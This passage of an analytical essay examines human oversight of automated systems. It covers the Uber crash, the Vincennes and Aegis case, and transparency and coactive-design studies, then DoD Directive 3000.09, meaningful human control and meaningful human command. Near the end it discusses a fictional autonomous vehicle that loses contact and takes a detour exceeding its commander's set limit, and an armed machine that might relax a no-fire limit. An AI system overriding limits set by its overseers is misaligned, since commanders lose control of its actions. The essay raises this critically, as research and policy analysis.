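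The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors, along with Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs. It also called prolonged distraction a typical effect of the complacency that automation produces. Uber filmed its operators but rarely checked the recordings, and it had removed the second operator who used to share the work. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* adds that Arizona's oversight committee for self-driving cars met only twice, and that officials had collected no safety information from the companies.

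The legal consequences were less evenly spread. Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks. In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor said there was no basis for criminal charges against the company. That November, Insurance Journal's *New NTSB Report in Fatal Crash in Arizona Involving Autonomous Vehicle* (2019) reported that prosecutors had not yet decided whether to charge the driver. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

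The only person convicted was therefore the one nearest to the crash, as Elish had feared. But Vasquez is less sympathetic than the operators at Three Mile Island, who were trying to do their jobs with misleading instruments. Her steering wheel and brakes worked, and she was watching a screen she had brought with her, so she deserved some of the blame. Her bearing all of the criminal punishment is harder to justify, because Uber had given one person a monotonous job that people are known to do badly and then seldom checked how she was doing it.

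Part of the explanation is that a prosecutor can prove one person's lapse from a video. Uber's failings came from separate decisions about classification, false alarms, radar and staffing, probably made by different people, and each had some technical or practical reason. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. But Uber could have chosen differently. When it resumed testing in December 2018, it had changed its radar frequency so that Volvo's emergency brakes could stay on. It also put a second operator back in the car and began monitoring operators' attention in real time.

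### The captain and the contractor

Investigators can also fail to ask about the developer at all. Ding found that the Defense Department's 153-page report on the Vincennes refers to the captain, Will Rogers, more than 70 times and to the operators' level of experience nearly 20 times, but never mentions RCA, which developed the Aegis system. *Machine Failing* attributes such omissions to the make-up of military boards of inquiry, whose members are usually operators themselves and want to avoid implicating senior procurement officials.

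A count of names is a crude measure of blame, since any account of the shootdown would have to mention the captain, Rogers, often. The Navy did not discipline him, and later gave him a medal for his period in command. The report's omission of RCA matters more, because the official account therefore left out the dispute over the altitude display and the Navy's brief review of the requirements.

Some of the victims' families sued the United States and companies that had helped build Aegis. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed the claims because they arose from combat, and it extended this protection to the companies. Under an earlier Supreme Court decision, *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a military contractor can also defeat a claim of defective design by showing that the government approved reasonably precise specifications, that the equipment met them,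 and that the contractor disclosed any dangers it knew of and the government did not.

Combined with waterfall development, this defence gives contractors a poor incentive, because a company that delivers exactly what the written requirements say may have some legal protection even if crews cannot use the result safely. A maker of ordinary cars has no such defence, which is one reason Uber had more to fear from a civil suit than RCA did. International negotiators have not proposed a remedy. Castellanos-Jankiewicz notes that their latest draft on autonomous weapons assigns no responsibility to the companies that build them.

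### Law, evidence and will

In all these cases, some person had a meaningful choice about the risk, even if the operator did not. Sparrow's responsibility gap, in which nobody is to blame because the machine chose freely, remains hypothetical, and the more pressing gaps have more ordinary causes.

Two of the obstacles to holding someone responsible are legal. Article 30 of the Rome Statute makes it hard to convict people who knowingly take a serious risk with civilians' lives, and American law largely shields contractors from lawsuits by victims of combat. Governments wrote or accepted these rules and could change them, for example by making it a crime to deploy a weapon recklessly. They would have to choose the defendant carefully, because a lower standard of intent could create a new moral crumple zone if prosecutors used it against the sergeant who pressed the launch button and not the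 general who accepted the error rate.

There are also gaps in the evidence. A drone without a data link may leave its own side no video or log, and none of the recorders in the battalion that shot down Lieutenant White were working. In contrast, Uber's car recorded its classifications to a tenth of a second and filmed its operator's face. A recorder on an attack drone would probably be destroyed in the explosion or end up with the enemy. Armed forces could more easily keep the settings, test results and intelligence that people had before launch, which are also the best evidence of what those people knew.

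Better records help only if someone is willing to use them. Uber had the video that would have revealed distracted operators, and the Navy could have asked RCA how it designed the display. Matthias seems to have moved towards a similar view. In 2004 he attributed the responsibility gap to how learning machines work. In 2023 he told The Irish Times that society could close the gap only by taking on the biggest technology firms and wealthy people "who can afford to ignore every rule".

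## Can better design give the operator understanding and control back?

Uber's changes to staffing and monitoring after Elaine Herzberg's death made it more likely that somebody would be watching the road, but they did not show that person what the software had detected or was about to do. Researchers working with armed forces have tried to build machines that show operators this information, and to change how people and machines share the work.

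### Showing what the robot is doing, why, and what comes next

In 2014 Jessie Chen of the US Army Research Laboratory and her colleagues turned the idea of transparency into a design model with three levels, which follow Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. Chen's team describes its experiments with the model in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018). For a robot that has stopped in a corridor because of a hanging plastic sheet, a designer might write these messages:

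- **Present action:** Going to the north room. Stopped.
- **Reasoning:** Scanner shows a wall ahead. Looking for another route.
- **Prediction and uncertainty:** Will go through the east room and arrive in two minutes. The far door may be closed.

An operator who reads the second message and can see the sheet on the video knows what the robot has got wrong. The third message is a warning that the robot is about to drive through a room where squad members are standing.

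*Being Transparent about Transparency* (Lyons, 2013) proposes a rival model in which the robot also reports which step of its task it has reached. Lyons gives the example of a rescue robot that hovers over one spot. Hovering is normal if the robot is checking a victim for signs of life, but suggests a fault if it is supposed to be flying home.

Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, tested Chen's model with people directing several kinds of unmanned vehicle. For each mission, software recommended a plan and a backup. Its first choice was wrong in three out of eight missions because of outside information, such as the commander's intent or new intelligence. Each participant used one display that showed only the plan, another that added the reasoning, and a third that also showed what the software was unsure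 of, such as how fog would affect a vehicle's speed.

*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defence science organisation, reports that participants accepted good plans 87 percent of the time when they saw the reasoning, an improvement of 11 percent over seeing the plan alone. Also showing them the uncertainty raised this only to 89 percent. Chen's team reports that participants were also best at rejecting bad plans with the fullest display, and that their workload and response times did not increase. When Stowers and colleagues replicated the study, people again performed best with the fullest display but took longer to respond.

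Selkowitz and colleagues, also using Chen's model, tested whether people could follow what a single robot was doing. Participants watched a simulated robotic mule carry supplies for an infantry squad and answered questions about it. They understood the robot's reasons and predicted its future state better when the display included its own predictions. Adding information about its uncertainty brought no further benefit. The experiment supports the idea that transparency helps people understand and predict a robot's behavior, but it did not test whether they could step in, because participants never had to take control of the mule.

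### Do explanations help people catch mistakes?

A convincing explanation can make people trust a bad recommendation, though whether it does seems to depend on small details. In experiments by Wright and colleagues, people guided a convoy while software called RoboLeader suggested route changes. When the software gave a reason, such as dense fog ahead, they were less likely to accept its suggestions uncritically. When it also gave the age of the fog report, they did about as badly as people who had received no reason, perhaps because they did not know how to interpret an hour-old report. In a second experiment, where participants had information about both routes, reasons helped little and worsened the performance of people who had described themselves as prone to complacency.

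The most systematic recent evidence comes from a group at the University of Western Australia. In the group's studies, participants choose between two unmanned vehicles for each mission, with advice from software that is usually right. The basic display shows how much weight the software gives to speed, fuel use and the risk of detection. The fuller display adds charts of how the software scored each vehicle and which conditions, such as rain, it took into account.

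*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) reports an experiment in which 131 students made faster and more accurate decisions with the fuller display. The experiment also tested whether it helped to show the software's confidence as "somewhat" or "highly" confident. On missions with the lower rating, students rejected more advice, both bad and good, so they gained nothing overall.

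Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, then let people choose when to see the fuller display, hoping they would read it more carefully. Participants chose it on only 39 percent of missions in one experiment and 43 percent in another, and their decisions were no more accurate as a result. Requiring everyone to use the fuller display also produced no significant overall gain in accuracy. Because this conflicted with their earlier results, the researchers pooled six of their experiments.

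| Experiment | Telling good advice from bad with the fullest display | Response time | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercado and colleagues, 2016 | Better | No increase | No increase |
| Stowers and colleagues | Better | Slower | No increase |
| Tatasciore and colleagues, 2024 | Better | Faster | Lower |
| Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025, first experiment | No significant change | No significant change | Not measured separately |
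| Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025, second experiment | No significant change | Faster | No significant change |
| Six experiments pooled by Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025 | Better | Faster | Lower |

The pooled improvement came almost entirely from people accepting more good advice. They were no better at rejecting bad advice, and they became more inclined to agree with the software in general. In the first of the 2025 experiments, the fuller display raised the acceptance of good advice from 88 to 92 percent. The software was right in 80 missions out of 100, so people made about three more good decisions per 100 missions. That gain is worthwhile for choosing a vehicle, but a soldier deciding whether to fire most needs help when the software is wrong, as it was in the other 20 missions.

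The design of the task suggests why bad advice is harder to catch. If the software overlooked rain on a vehicle's route, its chart had no rain symbol, and the participant had to compare the chart with the map to notice the omission. An explanation shows what a machine took into account, so it can look complete even when the machine has missed the most important fact. Suppose the Patriot that shot down the Tornado had displayed an explanation that the object's speed and descent matched an anti-radiation missile. That would have been true, and might have made the crew more confident. A message that the battery had no codes for one form of friendly identification would have been more useful.

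Transparency sometimes helps. In an earlier experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, which Tatasciore and colleagues summarise, a fuller display helped people reject bad advice from software that was often wrong. It did not help when the software was highly reliable, probably because people then checked it less closely. This is a problem for armed forces, which would rather buy the more reliable software.

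The fear that more information will overload operators has less support. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a review of 17 studies, found that workload rose in only two. However, only four of the 17 used experts in the task. Lyons had warned against relying on studies in which novices use a robot briefly, because training can change how people see and rely on the robot.

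Skraaning and Jamieson, the critics of simple laboratory tasks, ran three experiments with licensed nuclear operators. In one, operators rated their awareness higher when they heard a spoken message about which equipment had failed and why, but not when the message left out the reason. In another, software ran the start-up of the whole plant, and extra displays showed what the software was doing. The operators then noticed fewer irregularities in the plant and made fewer checks. They may have been watching the automation instead of the plant, as a soldier might watch a robot's status panel and miss what its camera shows.

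### Coactive design

Chen's model helps designers decide what a machine should show, but takes the division of work largely as given. Coactive design, which Johnson set out in a 2014 doctoral dissertation, starts from how people and machines depend on each other. Wilcox and Chenoweth (2017), in *Unmanned Tactical Autonomous Control and Collaboration (UTACC) Immediate Actions*, applied it to sudden encounters between the enemy and a four-person US Marine team that includes robots. In their example of route planning, a Marine may be better at choosing a route while a robot has better information about the surroundings, so the team does best if the robot shares that information and the Marine plans.

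The designer breaks a job into subtasks and asks who could do each one and who could support them. The next step is to write down what must be observable, predictable and directable for that support to work. These three requirements closely match the tests of whether an operator can see what a robot is doing, predict what it will do and change its behavior. For a robot searching a room, the table might look like this:

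| Subtask | Who can do it | Who can support | What the operator must observe | What the operator must predict | What the operator must be able to direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go through the doorway | Robot | Operator, by finding another way in | Width of the gap and of the robot | Whether it will enter or stop | Which entrance it uses |
| Scan the room | Robot | Operator, by spotting gaps in the search | Areas its sensors have covered | Where it will look next | A second look at any corner |
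| Recognise a person | Operator | Robot, by marking warm shapes | The image behind each mark | What it tends to miss | A view from another angle |
| Decide that the room is clear | Operator | Robot, by mapping what it could not see | Places still hidden | Whether it will stay or move on | An order to wait |

With the first row, the designers of the robot that would not enter a doorway would have known to show its operators the width of the gap. The last row affects the software more deeply. If the robot searches a room and the operator decides whether it is clear, the operator needs to know what the robot failed to see, such as the space behind a sofa. A report that the search is finished is not enough. The software therefore has to record what the sensors covered as well as where the robot drove, and engineers can learn this from the table before they write the mapping code.

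Such tables can also give the operator too much to handle. This one lists 12 things for the operator to observe, predict or direct in a single room. With five robots in five rooms there would be 60, so the designer still has to decide which to show on the screen and when.

Coactive design is plausible but has little experimental support. The review of 17 transparency studies found none that tested it, and Wilcox and Chenoweth aimed to produce a list of requirements for the Marine Corps. To show that the method works, researchers would need to build two versions of a robot, one with it and one without, and compare how well operators predict and correct them.

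### Adjustable autonomy and playbooks

An operator's needs also change during a mission. With adjustable autonomy, the operator can give the robot more freedom when the work is routine and take some back when it becomes difficult. Meijer, Kemmeren and colleagues (2024), in *Situational Graphs for Robotic First Responders*, built such a system for Dutch police, who want robots to inspect illegal drug laboratories before people go in. It has four settings:

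1. The robot chooses where to go and how to get there.
2. The operator chooses the destination and the robot plans the route.
3. The operator chooses one action at a time, such as opening a door.
4. The operator drives by remote control.

The operator and the planning software use the same map, which shows where the robot has been, what it has found and which areas remain unexplored, so someone who takes over can see the information the robot was using to plan. The robot also asks the operator to take remote control when it detects a person or a chemical container. Its designers fix these triggers before the mission, so an operator can learn when to expect a request, but the robot will not ask for help with a danger they did not include. Meijer and colleagues tried an early version in a mock drug laboratory to collect users' comments and revise the design.

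Giving operators several settings can bring back the mode confusion that troubled users of the Idaho robots. Sharing control also may not save effort. In *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces*, a recent civilian experiment with 28 people, full automation reduced the workload compared with manual control, but shared control did not. *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a recent review, concludes that the effects of autonomy depend on how people and machines share control, how smoothly responsibility passes between them and whether the person stays aware.

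Designers also have to decide what happens if the operator does nothing. *An Overview of Humans and Autonomy for Military Environments* (Barnes, Chen and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which pedestrians crossed the path of a simulated robot. Under "management by consent", the robot stopped, suggested what to do and waited for approval. Under "management by exception", it carried out its choice unless the operator overrode it. In a third condition, it acted alone. The software was right either 60 or 90 percent of the time.

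Management by exception gave the best results overall. Operators corrected many of the unreliable software's mistakes and mostly left the reliable software alone. When the robot needed their consent, they more often overruled it when it was right, yet they trusted it more than when it acted alone, even though they did worse. An earlier experiment in the same programme had suggested that letting people override the software could be counterproductive, so the advantage of management by exception may not hold for every task.

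This is evidence that an operator in the loop is not always safer than one on the loop. It does not show that the Army was wrong to require consent for Patriot launches through Weapon Safe, because the experiment counted correct decisions, and shooting down a friendly aircraft has very different consequences from waiting too long to fire at a suspicious one.

A US Defense Department project called IMPACT developed playbook control for mixed groups of unmanned vehicles. The operator calls up a ready-made plan, or play, such as scouting a road with two drones and a ground robot. The software proposes vehicles and routes, and the operator can ask for an explanation and change the conditions the plan must meet. If the route avoids a bridge that the operator knows has reopened, the operator can remove the condition that excludes the bridge, and the software plans again.

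In simulations that Barnes and colleagues review, the RoboLeader software helped people redirect up to eight robots faster than they could by hand. In another simulation, four robots trapped a moving vehicle 96 percent of the time when the operator chose where each robot should end up and the software calculated the routes, and 86 percent when the software did everything. The difference could be due to chance, but the result shows that keeping a person in charge of the plan need not make the robots less effective. Plays help least when events no longer fit any of them. The operator must then notice the mismatch and direct the robots another way, which is the kind of takeover that Bainbridge warned about.

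### Design sessions with soldiers

Designers can find out what operators need by putting them in a realistic mission before the robot exists. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) describes how this was done at the Dutch research organisation TNO. In the scenario, an explosion damages a block of flats in a fictional country. One team of soldiers and unarmed, dog-shaped robots searches for victims, while another secretly looks for the people who may have caused the blast.

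Eight soldiers then walked through the scenario on a treadmill in virtual reality. The researchers had planned situations in which the robot would be in view, out of sight or cut off by a lost connection. A week later the soldiers returned for a workshop, where they discussed what mattered to them in this kind of mission and which aims, such as speed and care, might conflict.

The soldiers wanted control, but not if it meant approving many of the robot's actions. They felt they lost control when the robot was out of sight and they did not know what it was doing. They also could not always tell whether a robot in front of them was friendly. The researchers turned such complaints into requirements for the next version, including fewer messages and a display of the robot's position and activity.

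Other comments would have been hard to get from engineers alone. The robot's camera was only 70 centimetres above the floor, so it could miss things a standing soldier would see. An enemy who spotted the robot would know that troops were close behind. The robot also could not arrest anyone, so the researchers considered requiring it to stay near the soldiers.

Iterative software development depends on getting this kind of feedback early. But a discussion among eight people about a robot that might exist in about eight years cannot show that the finished machine will be easy to control. People in the pedestrian experiment trusted the arrangement they performed worse with, so soldiers may also ask for the wrong thing. Sessions like these are good for finding missing requirements, but designers still need to measure whether meeting those requirements improves operators' performance.

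### When there is no time or no link

At a typical reading speed of four words a second, a 20-word explanation takes five seconds to read. By Hawley's estimate, that is at least half the time the Patriot crew had to decide about the Tornado. Tatasciore and colleagues noted in 2025 that greater transparency has not made up for the harm that time pressure does to decisions. Chen's team accepts that an operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its likely result.

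A system can give its operator more time to react by reporting uncertainty as soon as it arises. If Uber's software had warned of an unknown object when it first failed to identify Herzberg, Rafaela Vasquez might have looked up in time. But self-driving cars often fail to identify harmless objects, so most such warnings would be false alarms.

If the decision will take only a second or the link may fail, people have to make more of the choices in advance. Van Diggelen and colleagues call this prior control, as opposed to real-time control during the mission. In their example, a surveillance drone may come across civilians. With real-time control, an operator who sees civilians on the video takes over and decides whether the drone should fly higher to protect their privacy. With prior control, the operator decides before takeoff that the drone must not fly low over civilians. People have longer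 to think about a decision made in advance, but know less about the situation it will apply to. Van Diggelen and colleagues therefore recommend using both kinds of control where possible.

Designers can prepare for a lost link by anticipating what might go wrong and giving the robot an instruction for each case. A robot searching a building might return to the entrance after 30 seconds without a signal. An armed drone might fly to a safe area if it has not found its target within ten minutes. Some weapons already have limits on where they may act alone. The Goalkeeper naval gun, for example, fires automatically only at fast incoming missiles in open waters, where targets are easy to identify and falling debris does less harm.

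These instructions depend on the robot's ability to tell when they apply. A drone cannot obey a ban on low flight over civilians if it misidentifies them as soldiers, and nobody can correct the error without a communications link. It can stay inside a permitted area only if it can determine its position, which jamming may prevent. A time limit is more dependable, because the drone needs only a working clock to follow it.

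## What do military rules and international law require of the operator?

A time limit on a drone's flight protects people only if developers build it in and operators set it sensibly. Armed forces can leave such choices to each project or make rules about them. A rule that somebody must be present to approve or stop an attack is easy to write and check, but requiring that person to understand the weapon well enough to use that power is harder. The Patriot crews of 2003 did not understand their weapon that well.

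### Appropriate levels of human judgment

The best-known national rule is the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. Its central provision requires designers to let the people in charge exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The directive does not define "appropriate". Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that neither version makes clear what the appropriate level is or who decides. American diplomats have defended the word as deliberately flexible, because no single level of human involvement suits every weapon. A gun that shoots down missiles over the open sea, for example, needs less human attention than a drone that hunts trucks near a town. This is a fair point, but outsiders can judge a flexible standard only by seeing how officials apply it.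 DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to discuss specific weapons they had reviewed. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that they were still saying little in June 2026.

The provision covers commanders as well as operators, so a commander who chooses the place and time of an attack might supply all the judgment, leaving none to the operator. Officials still cite the directive as if it required a "human in the loop", as one did in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the phrase did not appear in the 2012 version, and the 2023 revision did not add it.

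The directive is more specific about interfaces, which must be "readily understandable" to trained operators and should make clear which actions the operators need to take and which the system will take. Interfaces must also give operators "transparent feedback on system status" and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The armed services must certify that operators have had training in what the system can do. If a weapon cannot complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must break off or get more input from the operator.

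Parts of the directive describe the accidents well. It defines failure as an "actual or perceived" loss of function, and lists faulty interaction between people and machines among the causes. The USS McCain crew's mistaken belief that they had lost steering would count as a failure under this definition, although the directive would not have applied to the ship's steering because it was not a weapon.

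These provisions require more than a person's presence, but they do not require the operator to understand why the weapon selects a target. A screen that reads "tracking target, ready to fire" gives feedback on the system's status without explaining why the software selected that target. The directive does require technology that "relevant personnel" can explain, but those personnel might be engineers thousands of miles away.

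The directive also sets no passing score for how well operators understand the system. Suppose testers slip ten friendly aircraft, mislabelled as missiles, into an exercise, and the crew spots all ten. A crew that normally misses one in five would still get a perfect score about 11 percent of the time (0.8¹⁰). With 50 mislabelled aircraft, it would do so only about once in 70,000 exercises. The directive lets officials decide how many such cases to test and how many mistakes are too many.

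### Which weapons get a senior review

A new autonomous weapon normally needs the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before the armed forces can use it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The Pentagon's head of research joins them for the first, and its head of acquisition for the second. A weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets or surroundings change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it.

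The first review comes before most of the design is fixed, which should reduce the late feedback that Ding blames for several accidents. In that review, officials must check that the design lets people exercise appropriate judgment. But only the second review explicitly covers the interface, the training and the procedures for switching functions off, and by then a bad interface may be expensive to change.

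Many weapons never reach these officials. The table applies the directive's definitions to some typical cases.

| System | How the directive classifies it | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Unarmed robot that searches buildings | Outside the directive | No |
| Drone that follows a truck its operator marked | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Software that proposes targets for an operator to select | Semi-autonomous | No |
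| Battery that defends a base against incoming missiles unless its crew stops it | Operator-supervised, for local defence | No |
| Drone that attacks any truck it finds in an area | Autonomous | Yes |

The drone in the last row counts as autonomous because its operator has chosen only a type of target. Choosing a particular column of tanks would count as selecting a target, but choosing a model of tank would not.

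The exemptions depend mostly on a person's role, and much less on how well that person can perform it. A weapon is semi-autonomous if an operator selects each target, even if the operator accepts every suggestion within a second. A defensive battery needs no senior review if its crew can stop it, although the Patriot crews of 2003 could have stopped theirs and did not. Hawley argues that a poorly trained crew makes any system fully automatic in practice. If so, some exempt weapons need the review as much as the non-exempt ones do. Exempt weapons must still meet the directive's general requirements for interfaces, testing and training, but under ordinary procurement rules.

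The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review if there is an urgent military need. Congress has since addressed notification of these waivers in Section 1061 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026*.

Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande see a different gap. In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, they argue that officials still think of an autonomous weapon as a drone or missile, even though the decision to strike is moving into software that directs many of them. Such software might compare hundreds of video feeds, pick out a truck and send the nearest drone. An official who examined only the drone would find a machine that flies where it is sent. Bondar and Mande want the directive to cover any software that can select and engage targets without further human input, so that reviews examine whatever makes the decision. They also want American forces to start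 experimenting with autonomy sooner.

### The 2026 revision

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered it to review the directive every year. The memorandum's main aim is to speed up the military's adoption of AI. It also calls for controllable systems, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes "and take corrective action as needed". This definition does not require the ability to predict what a system will do, so a weapon might satisfy it even if a person could correct the weapon only after its first mistake.

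Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a hurried update might shorten testing or reduce commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, would keep the directive's basic definitions and update them. That month, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The Pentagon could then no longer drop the phrase on its own, but it would presumably still decide what "appropriate" means.

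The 90-day deadline passed on 3 September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met it, so some of the 2023 provisions may have changed.

### Meaningful human control

The main alternative to the term "appropriate" is "meaningful". Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty article that requires legal reviews of new weapons, began calling for meaningful human control over individual attacks in 2013. In a 2016 briefing for the group, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes started from two ideas that they expected most people to accept: a machine should not use force without any human control, and a person who presses a "fire" button when a computer prompts them, without understanding the situation, is not really in control. The word "meaningful" was therefore meant to require more than having a person present.

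Later definitions vary. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, list four elements that most of them share:

- The operator has enough training and information to make informed decisions.
- The operator can intervene, and has time to understand what is happening first.
- The weapon is predictable, reliable and well tested.
- Somebody is accountable at every stage, from design to retirement.

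An operator who met the first two requirements could see what the weapon was doing and change it in time. Meeting the third would help the operator predict what the weapon would do.

In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a more exact account with two conditions. The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in its design or use to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and to understand that others may justifiably hold them responsible for those effects.

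The Patriot battery that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 fails the tracking condition. Its commanders had good reason to destroy missiles aimed at the battery and a stronger reason to spare allied aircraft. To act on both reasons, the system had to distinguish a Tornado from a missile. Its criteria for identifying missiles were too broad for that. The identification equipment had failed, and the poorly informed crew did not correct the mistake.

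The tracing condition is harder to apply. The crew decided to fire but did not know enough about how the computer could go wrong. People who had tested the system knew that it sometimes misclassified aircraft, but they were not operating the battery in Kuwait. If a senior officer knew the test results and sent the batteries to war anyway, that officer might satisfy the condition. If no one had both the knowledge and the authority, then no one satisfied it.

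This example shows how little the two conditions may require of the operator. Programmers could have improved tracking by narrowing the criteria, as the British board recommended, without the crew learning anything. A well-informed general could satisfy the tracing condition even if the crew understood very little. The account does more to explain what makes someone responsible for a weapon than to ensure that the person at the screen can catch its mistakes. It does, however, require more than putting a person beside the machine, which by itself satisfies neither condition.

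### The Red Cross and unpredictable weapons

In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war and helps victims of armed conflict, recommended that governments ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. For all other autonomous weapons, it proposed limits on the types of target, the length and area of the operation, and the situations in which armed forces may use them. It also proposed that people supervise these weapons and be able to step in or switch them off.

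The ban on unpredictable weapons comes closest to requiring that operators really understand their weapons. It exists because the law of war requires attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage, and they can't do either if they don't know what their weapon will do. The ICRC applies the ban to how people use a weapon as well as to its design, so the same drone might be acceptable over a desert and illegal over a city.

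It is hard to decide how much understanding is enough. Suppose testers fly a drone at trucks in open country 1,000 times and it attacks the wrong object 20 times. A commander who uses it in similar country can expect it to attack the wrong object about 2 percent of the time. In a town, where nobody has tested it, the rate could be 2 percent or 30. The proposed ban would probably prohibit using the drone in the town. It might also prohibit using it in open country if "explain" means that somebody must be able to say why the software made each of the 20 mistakes. Developers often cannot do this for software that has learned from examples, so such a strict reading would ban a great deal of AI targeting. A looser reading might permit any weapon with a known error rate.

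The limits on time and area work differently, by reducing how much the operator has to understand.

### Meaningful human command

Hepworth and colleagues think that meaningful human control, which they define as direct supervision by a person who can intervene, is the wrong requirement. In war, an enemy will try to break the link between person and machine, and waiting for a person gives up the speed that armies want from autonomy. They instead propose "meaningful human command", modeled on mission command, in which a commander gives subordinates a purpose and limits and lets them work out the method. Control would come mainly from certified limits on the machine's behavior, and from procedures and training, all settled before the mission.

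The term "advance control directives" comes from Kate Devitt, who proposed them in 2023. She modelled them on the documents in which patients state what treatment they want if they become unable to speak for themselves. Hepworth and colleagues use the term more broadly, for the whole relationship between a commander and a machine.

They illustrate it with a fictional story about an uncrewed vehicle that carries an unconscious soldier to a field hospital. The vehicle offers the commander three routes, and he chooses one that is partly hidden by trees. He orders it to put concealment before speed, to report if the enemy becomes more likely to detect it, and to contact him with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5 percent to the journey. When the vehicle slows down to raise less dust, this adds only 2 to 3 percent, so it just informs him. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and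 the way around would add 7 percent. The vehicle messages him, detects that the message has not arrived, and takes the detour anyway. His approval arrives during the detour.

On a 40-minute journey, the detour would take 48 seconds more than the limit allowed, and most people would want the vehicle to go ahead. Hepworth and colleagues present the decision as the kind of initiative a good soldier would show. But it also exposes a weakness in the proposal, because limits set in advance can replace live supervision only if they hold when the link fails, and this one did not. An armed vehicle ordered not to fire within 200 metres of a school might likewise lose contact and make an exception to serve its commander's broader purpose. To be workable, meaningful human command would need to separate limits that a machine may relax from those it may never relax.

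Hepworth and colleagues also acknowledge that a machine cannot trust its commander as a soldier can, and that researchers do not yet know how to define or measure a machine's understanding of its orders. In 2020, Robert Bunker assessed which principles of mission command could apply to armed robots. He answered "yes and no" for shared understanding, the commander's intent, mission orders and disciplined initiative. Hepworth and colleagues changed all four to "yes", partly because of a story they wrote in which a vehicle always interprets its orders sensibly. The story is poor evidence that a real vehicle would do the same.

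Castellanos-Jankiewicz criticizes control over jammed drones as an illusion. He was not writing about this proposal, but his criticism applies to it too. The ICRC also still calls for meaningful human control. The disagreement may be narrower than it appears, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions do not require live supervision either, and the ICRC's limits on time and area are also set in advance. The dispute is over whether prior limits can be enough when nobody can stop the weapon.

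Meaningful human command would require commanders to know what the machine can do before giving it orders, and to have realistic training with it. But the proposal includes no way to check whether a commander has met this standard, and it places much less weight on whether anyone understands what the machine is doing after it is deployed.

### When human judgment fails

These rules all assume that human judgment is worth protecting, but soldiers' own mistakes give some reason to doubt it. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes a mistake from August 2009, when he led a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Khost, Afghanistan. They had been fighting for about 20 hours, and intercepted radio messages indicated that the enemy was following them and getting closer. His snipers, looking through their scopes, reported enemy movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it.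 Ramos authorised them to fire, but they hit the wrong place and wounded two Rangers, one of whom nearly lost his eyesight.

Ramos's three sources agreed, but they may not have been independent. People who have just heard that the enemy is approaching are more likely to see a distant figure as an enemy. The two Patriot batteries that mistook an F/A-18 for a missile agreed with each other for a similar reason.

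Fatigue and danger do not explain every case. In August 2021 an American drone crew followed a white car through Kabul for hours, believing its driver was working for the Islamic State group. Their strike on the car killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The US Air Force's inspector general found no violation of the law but thought that one contributing factor was confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new evidence as support for what one already believes. The people involved had live video, a working link and plenty of time, so they would have met almost any rule that required only human presence.

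Ramos thinks that software which combined the sensor data and pointed out contradictions might have changed the outcome in 2009. He wants such software to inform the person who decides, and he does not conclude from such cases that armies should let machines decide wherever they make fewer mistakes. He accepts autonomous weapons in uncluttered places such as the open ocean. But he argues that AI cannot replace human judgment in close combat on the ground, because soldiers have to infer what people intend. For example, a child crouching by a road might be playing, hiding or planting a bomb.

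Examples like this show that the task is difficult, but not that people do it better than machines. That would require comparing their error rates on the same cases. The two wounded soldiers and the ten deaths in Kabul do not show that machines would do better either, because nobody knows what a machine would have done with the same information.

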